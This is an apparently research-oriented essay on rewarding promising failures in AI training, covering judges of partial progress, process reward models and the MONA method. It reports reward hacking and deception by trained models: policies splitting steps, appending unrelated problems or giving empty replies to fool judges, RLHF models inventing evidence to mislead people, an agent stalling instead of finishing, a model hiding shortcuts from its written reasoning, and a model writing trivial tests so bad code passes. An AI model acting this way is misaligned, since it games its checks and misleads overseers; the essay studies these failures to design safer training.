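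Suppose one task requires searching files, editing them and running tests, while another requires running tests and reading error messages. An agent that fails the first task could be weak at any of its three skills. If it fails both tasks for the same reason, the problem is probably how it runs tests. An agent from another branch can also help locate the weakness by solving a task that this agent failed. The other agent may have the missing skill even if it is weaker overall, which is a reason to keep it that wouldn't be visible in its score or its descendants.

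The method raised the success rate on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent by changing only the software around the language model. Liu and colleagues also prove that comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but their proof assumes a simplified setting in which the comparison correctly narrows down the possible faults. A misleading comparison could lead the agent to try to fix the wrong fault.

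Other recent systems try to improve the search itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people had set fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *LabBook* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which replays completed searches to train a better rule for choosing where to explore. Unsuccessful branches are useful in this training because the program can learn to recognize similar ones earlier.

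### Why keeping a variant risks less than reinforcing it

If a trainer spends 10 percent of a search on weak variants and none of them leads to a better variant, the rest of the search is unaffected, so it takes about 11 percent longer overall. Reinforcing a bad attempt can do more lasting harm, because the policy may then produce fewer attempts that could correct the mistake.

The trainer can also wait for evidence of success before reinforcing anything. Go-Explore first searches for a route that reaches a high score and only then trains a policy to follow it reliably. A weak early position can help the search find that route without being reinforced as a success in its own right. The final route may still contain useless detours.

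A stored attempt usually helps with only one problem. AlphaEvolve's language models don't learn from the programs they discover, so they begin the next problem with the same abilities. Zhang and colleagues' self-modifying agents are a partial exception, because their archive stores methods of working. With a newer language model, the best of these agents solved 59.5 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the original agent with the same model.

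But archives don't protect against a bad test. If an agent finds a way to cheat, the search builds on it more often because of its high score, and its descendants can inherit the cheat. Counting the descendants' successes makes the original agent look even more promising. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench runs, the language model that diagnosed failures could see the private tests, so it might have passed answers on to the agents. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and code changes. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the archive recorded where each change came from. If an overseer later discovers a cheat, they can use such a record to find the agent that introduced it and delete that agent's descendants while keeping the rest of the archive.

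## How well can judges predict which failures will lead somewhere?

The surest way to find out whether a failed attempt is promising is to continue it many times or, as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, to test its descendants. When that takes too much compute, or successes are too rare to count, a judge has to predict the outcome from the attempt itself. Judges can do this fairly well when they have information about what a finished solution looks like, but without it they often do little better than chance, even before anyone trains a policy on their scores.

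### Research ideas before and after testing

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts can judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, assigned at random within topics each researcher had chosen. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24.

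The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method. Each wrote a short paper on the results, and four or five reviewers scored it without knowing who or what had produced the idea. In an earlier study, reviewers with similar backgrounds had scored the same ideas as written proposals.

| Average score, out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
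|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before testing, reviewers preferred the AI ideas to the human ideas on every measure. After testing, the AI ideas had lower average scores, though with 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores dropped more than the human ideas' scores, and this difference is statistically significant.

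Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that the method would work. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers considered them, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. In six AI projects, the researchers used automatic scoring instead of a planned study with human raters, but the pattern remains when those six are excluded.

A drop in the average wouldn't matter much to a trainer who only needs to rank attempts, since the group-relative update cancels any points a judge adds equally to every attempt. But the reviewers also ranked the ideas poorly. The human ideas scored 4.8 for effectiveness both before and after testing, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.02. Reviewers predicted the average correctly but could not tell which ideas would work. For the AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement.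 With so few ideas and reviewers who often disagree, the study could have missed a moderate positive correlation.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave judges the simpler task of reading descriptions of two methods and predicting which one won on more benchmarks. On 45 pairs from language research, the majority vote of five experts was right 22 times, about as often as a coin flip. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled them.

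A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for searching papers got 29 of the 45 right. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 52 percent for the same model and search tool without the training. On 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, which the model could not have read about, it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time.

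In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model (8 billion parameters) on pairs of ideas from public benchmark rankings. It reached 77.1 percent accuracy, compared with 61.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 without special training. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

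| Test pairs | Trained small model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language research, small difference in results | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Language research, medium difference | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| Language research, large difference | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Other fields, any difference | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The trained model did better when one idea was clearly superior, but its advantage disappeared outside the field it had trained on. Part of that drop may be because the pairs from other fields included near ties. Mule and colleagues also trained versions that explain their choices. One of these still predicted well but ended up giving superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent.

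In an earlier paper, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), judges had to tell a study's real summary from a copy with altered results. Models were right 81.4 percent of the time and human experts 63.4 percent. Wen and colleagues consider this task much easier than comparing two separately written ideas. Even a correct comparison of two ideas doesn't show that the better one is worth pursuing, because both may fail.

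### Marks for incomplete proofs

Mathematics competitions usually mark solutions out of 7, with credit for partial progress, so researchers can compare an AI judge's marks with those of experts. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), AI models sorted 1,000 solutions into four classes of roughly equal size: correct (7 marks), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The models saw only the problem and the solution. The best model classified 54.0 percent of the solutions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

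Luong and colleagues also built a grader that receives a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its most common mistake was to confuse incorrect solutions with partial ones, a distinction a trainer needs to find promising failures. Yet its average marks for each AI system over 30 problems correlated with the experts' averages at 0.93 to 0.96. Averaging cancels many of the errors in single marks, so a grader can rank systems well and still be unreliable on a particular attempt.

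Judges are better at recognizing nearly complete proofs. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs without a reference solution. It tended to mark proofs that deserved 0 to 4 too generously and was more accurate on those that deserved 5 or more. On one set of proofs, it came within one mark of the human score 32 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always giving the most common mark. On another set, it did so 50 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always giving the most common mark.

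Mahdavi and colleagues explain that incomplete proofs are harder to mark fairly because a judge has to know whether the proof's approach can work, and being able to solve the problem another way isn't enough. Extra information therefore helps a great deal. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected expert marks for 435 AI-written proofs and compared them with marks from OpenAI's o3 model.

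| What the judge received besides the proof | Average error, in marks | Average bias, in marks |
|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| A reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| A marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Without this help, the judge was most biased on weak proofs, giving those that deserved 0 to 2 marks an average of 1.7 too many. Even with both aids, it sometimes rewarded a proof for resembling the marking scheme although the proof's central claim was false.

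Judges were also generous in newer tests. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts marked more than 1,300 AI-written, university-level proofs and passed 67.7 percent. One of the seven AI judges, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2 percent, so it must have passed at least about 70 percent of the proofs that the experts failed.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions so that each solution would lose a chosen number of marks. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two experts reached 0.76. The AI models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Several models gave 1 to 2 marks too many on average. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 when it argued for every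 possible mark and then rated the arguments. These were finished proofs with hidden flaws, so the test measures how well judges find errors more than how well they recognize a good start.

Experts disagree about partial progress too. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, several experts graded the same solutions. They agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 75.9 percent on whether the solution made useful progress. On a progress scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade in 56.2 percent of comparisons.

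A judge could mark every proof correctly and still be bad at predicting which ones are promising, because a proof can earn 3 marks for the easy parts and then follow an approach that can't be completed. None of these benchmarks tests whether proofs with higher marks more often lead to a solution when someone continues them or trains a model on them.

### Why a fairly accurate judge picks mostly false leads

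Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 failed attempts are promising, and that a judge classifies both promising and unpromising attempts correctly 77 percent of the time. The judge picks about 8 of the 10 promising attempts and 23 percent of the other 990, or about 228. So only about 3 percent of its picks are promising.

In general, if a share b of failures is promising and the judge is right with probability a about either kind, then

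share of picks that are promising = ab ÷ [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)]

| Accuracy of the judge | Half of failures promising | 1 in 10 promising | 1 in 100 promising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 64% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 77% | 77% | 27% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 68% | 16% |

These accuracies are illustrative. A judge that picks the better of two ideas 77 percent of the time may not classify single attempts as accurately.

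Such a judge can still be useful for search. A trainer who continued only its picks would find a promising attempt about once in 30 tries instead of once in 100. Reinforcing the picks is riskier, because about 29 of every 30 would push the policy toward something useless.

The group-relative update makes this worse, because it reinforces the best-scoring attempt even if none is promising. If 1 in 100 failures is promising, about 92 percent of groups of eight failures contain no promising attempt. The judge should therefore be able to give every attempt in a group the same low score.

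Choosing the top score from a larger group also selects for the judge's mistakes. Suppose true promise and the judge's error each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the score is their sum. With two attempts, the higher score overstates that attempt's promise by 0.4 points on average. With 16 attempts, the highest score overstates it by 1.25 points. The chosen attempt's true promise rises by the same amounts, so selection still helps here, but the top score becomes a less reliable estimate of that promise. If the judge's errors vary more than true promise does, most of the winner's lead is error.

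Selection can work well with a good judge. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different judges to pick the best proof for each problem. A judge given a reference solution and marking scheme, with five runs combined, picked proofs that averaged 4.14 marks. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. A judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

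### Which tasks allow good forecasts?

People judge progress well when they can see the steps and know what the end should look like. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) showed non-experts recordings of a robot making tea in six steps. One group of 18 people repeatedly rated how much of the task was complete, and another 18 rated the quality of the robot's performance. The table shows each group's average ratings at the end, out of 100.

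| What happened | Progress | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Everything went well | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup onto the table but finished the task | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| The robot missed the stirrer and went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
| The robot stirred without a stirrer | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| The robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

The average progress ratings closely followed the steps completed, with correlations from 0.895 to 0.983. In the recordings with mistakes, people also tended to agree more about progress than about quality. The ratings depended heavily on which question people were asked. Those asked about quality gave 91 to a robot that had dropped the cup at the start, apparently because its later movements looked good. A trainer who wants to know about progress should ask about it directly.

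A reference solution helps a judge of proofs in the same way. If there is none, a record of similar attempts and their outcomes can partly replace it, as it did for the models trained on past research results. Forecasts are hardest for a new approach to an unsolved problem, because the judge has no finished solution to compare it with and few similar cases to learn from.

A trainer can check a judge by continuing a random sample of failed attempts, including some that the judge rejected, to estimate how common promising failures are and how many the judge misses. But if only 1 in 1,000 failures is promising, a sample of 1,000 will contain none about 37 percent of the time.

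## What happens when a system is trained to look promising?

A judge makes more mistakes once a policy trains on its scores. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including attempts the judge overrates, so the policy produces more of them.

In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human opinions. People compared pairs of short video clips, a model learned to predict which clip they would prefer, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach one robot a backflip. But a robot hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp from the evaluators' viewpoint. The researchers solved this by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

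Written answers can mislead people in a similar way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with rewards meant to stand in for human approval. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. A detection method that works on models with planted misbehavior did not reliably catch these answers.

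### Why failures are easier to fake

In both experiments, someone could expose the mistake with a better check, such as moving the camera, looking up the answer or running more tests. If a judge gives full marks to a wrong answer, the trainer can use such a check to find the error and correct the score.

The final check doesn't protect against undeserved credit for a failed attempt. If a judge gives an attempt 0.3 because it seems close to a solution, the check only confirms that the attempt failed. To find out whether it was close, the trainer would have to continue the attempt or train on it and see what happens.

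When a group of attempts includes a real success, that success raises the group's average score, which can keep training from rewarding attempts that only look promising. But on the tasks where partial credit is most useful, most groups contain no success, so training gives the highest reward to the most convincing failure.

### How policies game step judges

Scoring each step should make a bad attempt harder to disguise, but the trainer still has to combine the step scores. The table compares four hypothetical replies to the same problem under three methods of combining scores, assuming the judge marks every step accurately.

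| Reply | Number of correct steps | Share of steps correct | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solution in 5 steps | 5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Failed attempt in 5 steps, one of them wrong | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same failed attempt split into 20 steps, one of them wrong | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One correct opening step, then nothing | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Counting correct steps ranks the split-up failure far above the complete solution. The other two rules give a lone opening step full marks.

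Policies have learned both tricks. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a judge that explains its assessment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on several rewards based on this judge.

One of these rewards added credit for the steps to the verdict:

reward = 0.4 × share of steps correct + 0.6 × verdict

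The policy began to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem correctly in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with the same answer. One wrong step lowers the score by about 0.02 points in a 19-step solution and 0.01 in a 39-step one. The group-relative update magnifies this small difference. If eight attempts each fail with one wrong step, and seven have 19 steps while the eighth has 39, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.47. The judge also had difficulty checking long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. Liu and colleagues' VPPO policy had learned to split its work in the same way.

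Another reward had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. The reward divided each step's credit by the number of steps so that longer solutions would not earn more in total, but it also subtracted the average step reward from every step. A correct solution therefore lost that average five times if it had five steps, but only once if it had one.

### Do format limits help?

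The most damaging trick appeared when Rahman and colleagues based the reward only on the judge's verdict and put no limits on the format. The policy learned to give a wrong answer and then add an easier, unrelated problem that it could solve. When asked how many minutes a walk would take, for example, it answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The correct answer was 204, but the judge gave the reply a perfect score.

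With the two judges that checked individual steps, training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. A judge that gave only a verdict seemed to work until about training step 400 and then failed suddenly. A long period of normal training is therefore weak evidence that a policy won't learn to fool its judge.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this trick by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With that rule, the policy trained on the explaining judge's verdict averaged 47.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for a policy trained on known answers. A trained judge can therefore be a good source of reward, at least for a training run of this length. But solutions the judge marked wrong earned no reward, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge could recognize a promising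 failure.

The policy split its solution into 39 steps under the same format limits. These limits can exclude a particular kind of reply, but they didn't prevent the splitting because each small step was in the correct format. A limit on the number of steps would reduce the reward from splitting, though it could also penalize solutions to problems that need many steps.

Rahman and colleagues had more success using step scores cautiously. They removed the penalty from correct steps in failed solutions, without rewarding those steps, and removed the reward from incorrect steps in successful ones. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 41.1 percent with the verdict alone to 44.0 percent. But without a penalty on the number of steps, the policy again learned to write longer and longer solutions.

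### Scoring by the weakest step

A trainer can stop a policy from raising its score with easy extra steps by scoring each attempt only as well as its weakest step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with PURE, an existing method of this kind. They compared two judges built from the same language model and the same set of solutions. One learned from human labels marking the first wrong step. The other learned without labels, from the probabilities the language model gave to each possible location of the first error.

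With the human-labelled judge, a general-purpose policy with 7 billion parameters collapsed after about 30 training iterations. It began to give empty or nearly empty replies, which the judge scored at about 0.65. With the other judge, the same policy lasted about 100 iterations and then learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it wrote only that 2n − 7 must equal 3 or −3. That judge scored such replies at 0.94 to 0.99.

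The opening step is promising, since most students who got that far could finish the problem. But the policy learned to produce such openings instead of solutions. Scoring by the weakest step encourages this, because every further step is another chance to lower the score. The trainer could require a final answer, but the policy might then add a guess to its opening.

Two other policies, already specialized in mathematics, finished training with the unlabelled judge and showed no sign of reward hacking. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored about 4 percentage points higher on average across three benchmarks than the same model trained on known answers. Both policies collapsed when trained with the human-labelled judge.

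To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third judge the same way as the human-labelled one, but on labels from the unlabelled judge. The empty replies disappeared, and the policy learned to write its full solution as one long step. This suggests that the pattern of labels affects which tricks work, but it doesn't explain why human labels led a judge to reward empty replies. A trainer could not have predicted either trick from the scoring rule alone.

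### An agent that doesn't finish

An agent can look busy for many turns without completing its task. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. Each task was to choose, order or trim shots, or to add sound and transitions to a finished sequence. An AI judge scored each turn. It gave +1 for finding useful new information, correcting a mistake or making an edit that advanced the task. It gave 0 for routine file operations and −1 for errors. The training method standardized these scores across attempts at the same turn and added half the result to each turn's outcome advantage.

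The process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30 of 50. The agent continued to inspect frames and call tools until it ran out of turns or space, often without submitting a result.

| Training reward | Overall score | Score on sound and transitions | Average number of turns | Attempts stopped by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
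| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus process reward at a constant weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus process reward that fades out | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

The agent trained at a constant weight scored 0.482 on choosing shots, well below the starting model's 0.657. Selecting every available shot would have scored 0.478.

The scoring rules help explain why the agent put off finishing. Suppose seven of eight attempts inspect another useful frame and earn +1, while the eighth saves its final answer and earns 0 because saving is a routine file operation. The eighth attempt gets a process advantage of −2.47 for that turn, which counts as about −1.24 at half weight. Unless its outcome advantage is larger than 1.24, training makes the agent less likely to save its answer at that point. The judge penalized repetition only when the agent ran exactly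 the same command three turns in a row with the same result, so looking at a slightly different frame each time avoided the penalty.

### Fading out the process reward

Zhao and colleagues also tried a version of Christiano's idea of a temporary hint. They kept the process reward at half weight for 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next 10, and used only the outcome reward for the last 20. They standardized the process scores before applying the weight, so dividing by the standard deviation didn't cancel the reduction.

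On the three shorter kinds of task, the agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome reward alone. The researchers trained each version only once, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The gain was much larger on sound and transitions (0.293 against 0.201). These tasks were the longest, and the starting model's attempts at them mixed good and bad turns the most, so it makes sense that judging turns separately helped most there.

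However, the outcome score for sound and transitions came entirely from another AI judge, which also supplied the outcome reward during training. Some of the gain could come from learning what this judge scores highly. For choosing and ordering shots, a program compared the agent's answer with the real trailer, and the results were mixed. Fading out the process reward lowered the score for choosing shots from 0.821 to 0.804 and raised the score for ordering them from 0.500 to 0.552.

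The schedule also depended on knowing when the process reward stopped helping. Zhao and colleagues chose it after seeing the outcome reward fall in the run with the constant weight. A trainer without a reliable outcome score would see only the rising process reward and might conclude that training was going well. Fading left some of the unwanted behavior in place, since limits still stopped 6.2 percent of attempts.

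### Penalties that hide the evidence

If an overseer tries to prevent such tricks by penalizing reasoning that mentions them, a policy can avoid the penalty by using the tricks without mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

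A judge who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. The penalty also made the remaining shortcuts harder to find, because the reasoning had been one of the best places to look for them.

A model's reasoning remains more useful as evidence if the reward doesn't score it. Zhao and colleagues, for example, gave their process judge the agent's actions and their results but not its separate reasoning. This is harder in mathematics, where the written steps that a process reward scores are themselves the reasoning. Trainers can let the model think in private and score only the solution it then presents. The private reasoning may still be dishonest or incomplete, and a reward for actions can change it indirectly. The video agent wrote longer reasoning after training with process rewards, although the judge was never given that reasoning.

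### Can another judge check the judge?

A second judge can check the first one's assessments for mistakes, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is needed. It studied AI judges that compare two answers, explain their criticisms and choose the better answer. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its criticisms were still flawed 26.1 percent of the time, compared with 44.2 percent for a smaller judge. With only two options, a judge can often guess correctly, so rewarding it for correct choices also reinforces bad explanations.

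But the second judge can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues had 49 critiques labelled as sound or flawed and asked AI models to classify them:

| Checking model | Correct without a human critique | Correct when comparing main points with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

The human critiques helped every model, but they are expensive to collect, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. They kept updating it during training, because a model trained on the judge's earlier critiques becomes less accurate as the judge changes. They also gave credit for a good critique only when the judge had chosen the right answer. That rule keeps the judge from earning credit for a persuasive explanation of a wrong choice, but a trainer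 can't use it to reward promising failures, because every failed attempt would get no credit.

Agreement among several assessments isn't a safe substitute for a correct answer either. Rahman and colleagues got good labels for their judge by taking majority votes among 16 AI-written checks of each solution. But when they rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, training went well for about 150 steps and then collapsed. The policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The votes on solutions were useful because the solutions came from a fixed model that wasn't being trained to win those votes.

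For the same reason, testing a judge before training may not show how well it will work as a reward. Gadetsky and colleagues used their human-labelled and unlabelled judges to choose the best of eight finished solutions from one fixed model. The chosen solutions were correct 60.0 and 60.1 percent of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. But when the judges were used as rewards, the human-labelled one led to collapse with all three policies and the unlabelled one with only one. A better test would be to train a small policy on the judge's scores and look at what it learns to write, although a more capable policy might still find other ways to exploit the judge.

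### Comparing the credit with real outcomes

The most direct safeguard is to check whether attempts that earn more credit lead to more successes. On problems with known answers, the trainer can stop training when the judge's scores rise but accuracy falls. This would have caught the appended problems and the unfinished trailers.

Mixing a few real outcomes into the reward is less dependable. Gadetsky and colleagues added a reward for correct final answers on 10 percent of the training data, but this didn't reliably delay the collapse, and in one case the policy collapsed earlier. They suggest that checking a larger share of answers, or giving the checked answers more weight, might help.

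Stopping training before a collapse can preserve useful progress. Before the human-labelled judge caused the smallest policy to collapse, the policy averaged 45.8 percent on the three benchmarks, compared with 43.2 percent for training on known answers. During the collapse, reward rose suddenly and replies became much shorter, so an overseer could have noticed it without checking any answers. The gradual growth from 19 steps to 39 gives no such clear signal, and longer solutions might even look like more careful work.

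A judge that is accurate on solved problems may still be wrong about failures on harder ones. The trainer can test this by continuing some failed attempts that earned credit and some that didn't, then comparing how often each kind succeeds, but the test takes many continuations when success is rare. If 1 in 100 continuations succeeds from the credited failures and 1 in 200 from the others, the trainer needs about 4,700 of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The trainer would also have to repeat the test during training, because a policy can learn to fool a judge that passed earlier. If no continuation succeeds on a problem, the test can't distinguish a good judge from one that the policy has learned to fool.

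## Can an overseer's forecast replace the observed result?

Comparing credit with real outcomes can show that a judge was fooled only if the policy can't tamper with those outcomes. A policy that acts over many steps may be able to tamper with them, for example by writing the tests later used to score its own program. An overseer could instead reward each action for how useful it looks in advance and ignore its actual result.

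Under this rule, a sensible step keeps its credit even if the attempt fails. In the earlier building example, the methodical search would earn credit for following the wall, and even for going through the door if nobody could have known that it would lock. The random walk would earn little, even if it happened to find the exit.

In 2014, Christiano proposed a version of this idea called *approval-directed agents*, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly after thinking about it at length. He expected mistakes to do less harm this way, because an agent whose overseer rates actions carelessly will probably just do careless work, while a capable agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers to achieve it. These agents are always guided by approval alone, whereas Christiano's temporary hint fades as the true reward takes over.

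In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, the research organization Ought (2022) compares two ways to train an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. An outcome-based adviser learns from business returns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them. Ought argues that process-based systems can work on tasks where trainers have no outcomes to learn from, such as long-range forecasting and theoretical research. It also argues that, in the longer term, these systems should avoid the disasters that could follow if powerful systems learned to game outcome measures.

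### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is *myopic*, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action. The overseer's approval supplies the foresight. The two methods look for the action with the highest value of

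ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It differs from a label that marks a step as correct, since a correct step can be useless. The robot-training method COACH also applied each human response only to the latest action.

In the corridor from earlier, where each step subtracts 1 point, a perfect overseer would forecast 7 points from cell 1 and 9 from cell 3. From cell 2, a step forward is worth −1 + 9 = 8 and a step back is worth −1 + 7 = 6, so the policy moves toward the exit.

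If the overseer mistakenly forecasts 10 points from cell 1, a step back from cell 2 is worth 9 and a step forward is still worth 8, so the policy moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 until time runs out. A potential-based bonus with the same error would not change the best policy, because the later rewards would still count. MONA doesn't count those rewards, so the policy will keep learning the mistake as long as the overseer keeps making it.

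Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly forecasts the total reward that the best policy would go on to earn, MONA finds a best policy. They also prove that if it exactly forecasts what some expert would go on to earn, MONA finds a policy that does at least as well as the expert. The policy can do better because at every step it picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position. MONA can therefore do more than imitate its overseer, at least when the forecasts are accurate.

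### Removing the reason to set up a cheat

MONA targets *multi-step* reward hacking, in which the policy follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. An example is writing easy tests and then writing a bad program that passes them. The overseer may see nothing wrong with either step, or may no longer have a reliable way to check the second step after the first. In *single-step* reward hacking, one undesired action, such as flattering a user, is enough to earn a high reward.

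Rewarding individual steps doesn't prevent undetected cheating if training still adds up the rewards. The policy then learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, including steps that set up a cheat the overseer can't see.

The paper's main theorem uses a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A policy has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. This requires a path of arrows from the policy's action, through that thing, to a reward the policy is optimizing.

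Under ordinary training, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the attempt. Every later reward counts, so the policy has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, training adjusts an action using only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Later states can't affect either of these, so the policy has no incentive to control what comes later. It still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making an action look better than it is.

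The theorem describes only what training rewards. A policy could still carry out the first half of a cheat because that step looked good on its own, and then complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such cheats, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The program's reward depended on the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. The setup represents tasks where an overseer has to rely on the AI system for part of the evaluation.

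Farquhar and colleagues trained a model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it ten times with each method. The methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also affected how the model learned to write tests.

A hypothetical choice between two sets of tests shows why this matters:

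| Tests written | Reward for the tests | Expected reward for the program | Value under ordinary training | Value under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ten copies of one easy test | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training had learned to cheat. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always gave the same answer.

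The MONA-trained model simply sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests that neither model had seen. It also tried some cheating strategies during training, but had no incentive to keep them.

Early signs of the difference appeared after 300 to 400 steps. Both models were writing better programs by then, but on a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of each word in a text, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA-trained model also tested whole sentences.

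MONA didn't reward thorough tests either, as the last column of the table shows. MONA seems to have worked because the model wrote reasonable tests from the start and training gave it little incentive to make them easier. If its first tests had been correct but useless, this approval would not have taught it to write better ones, so an overseer who wanted thorough tests would have to reward thoroughness.

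### Blocking the camera

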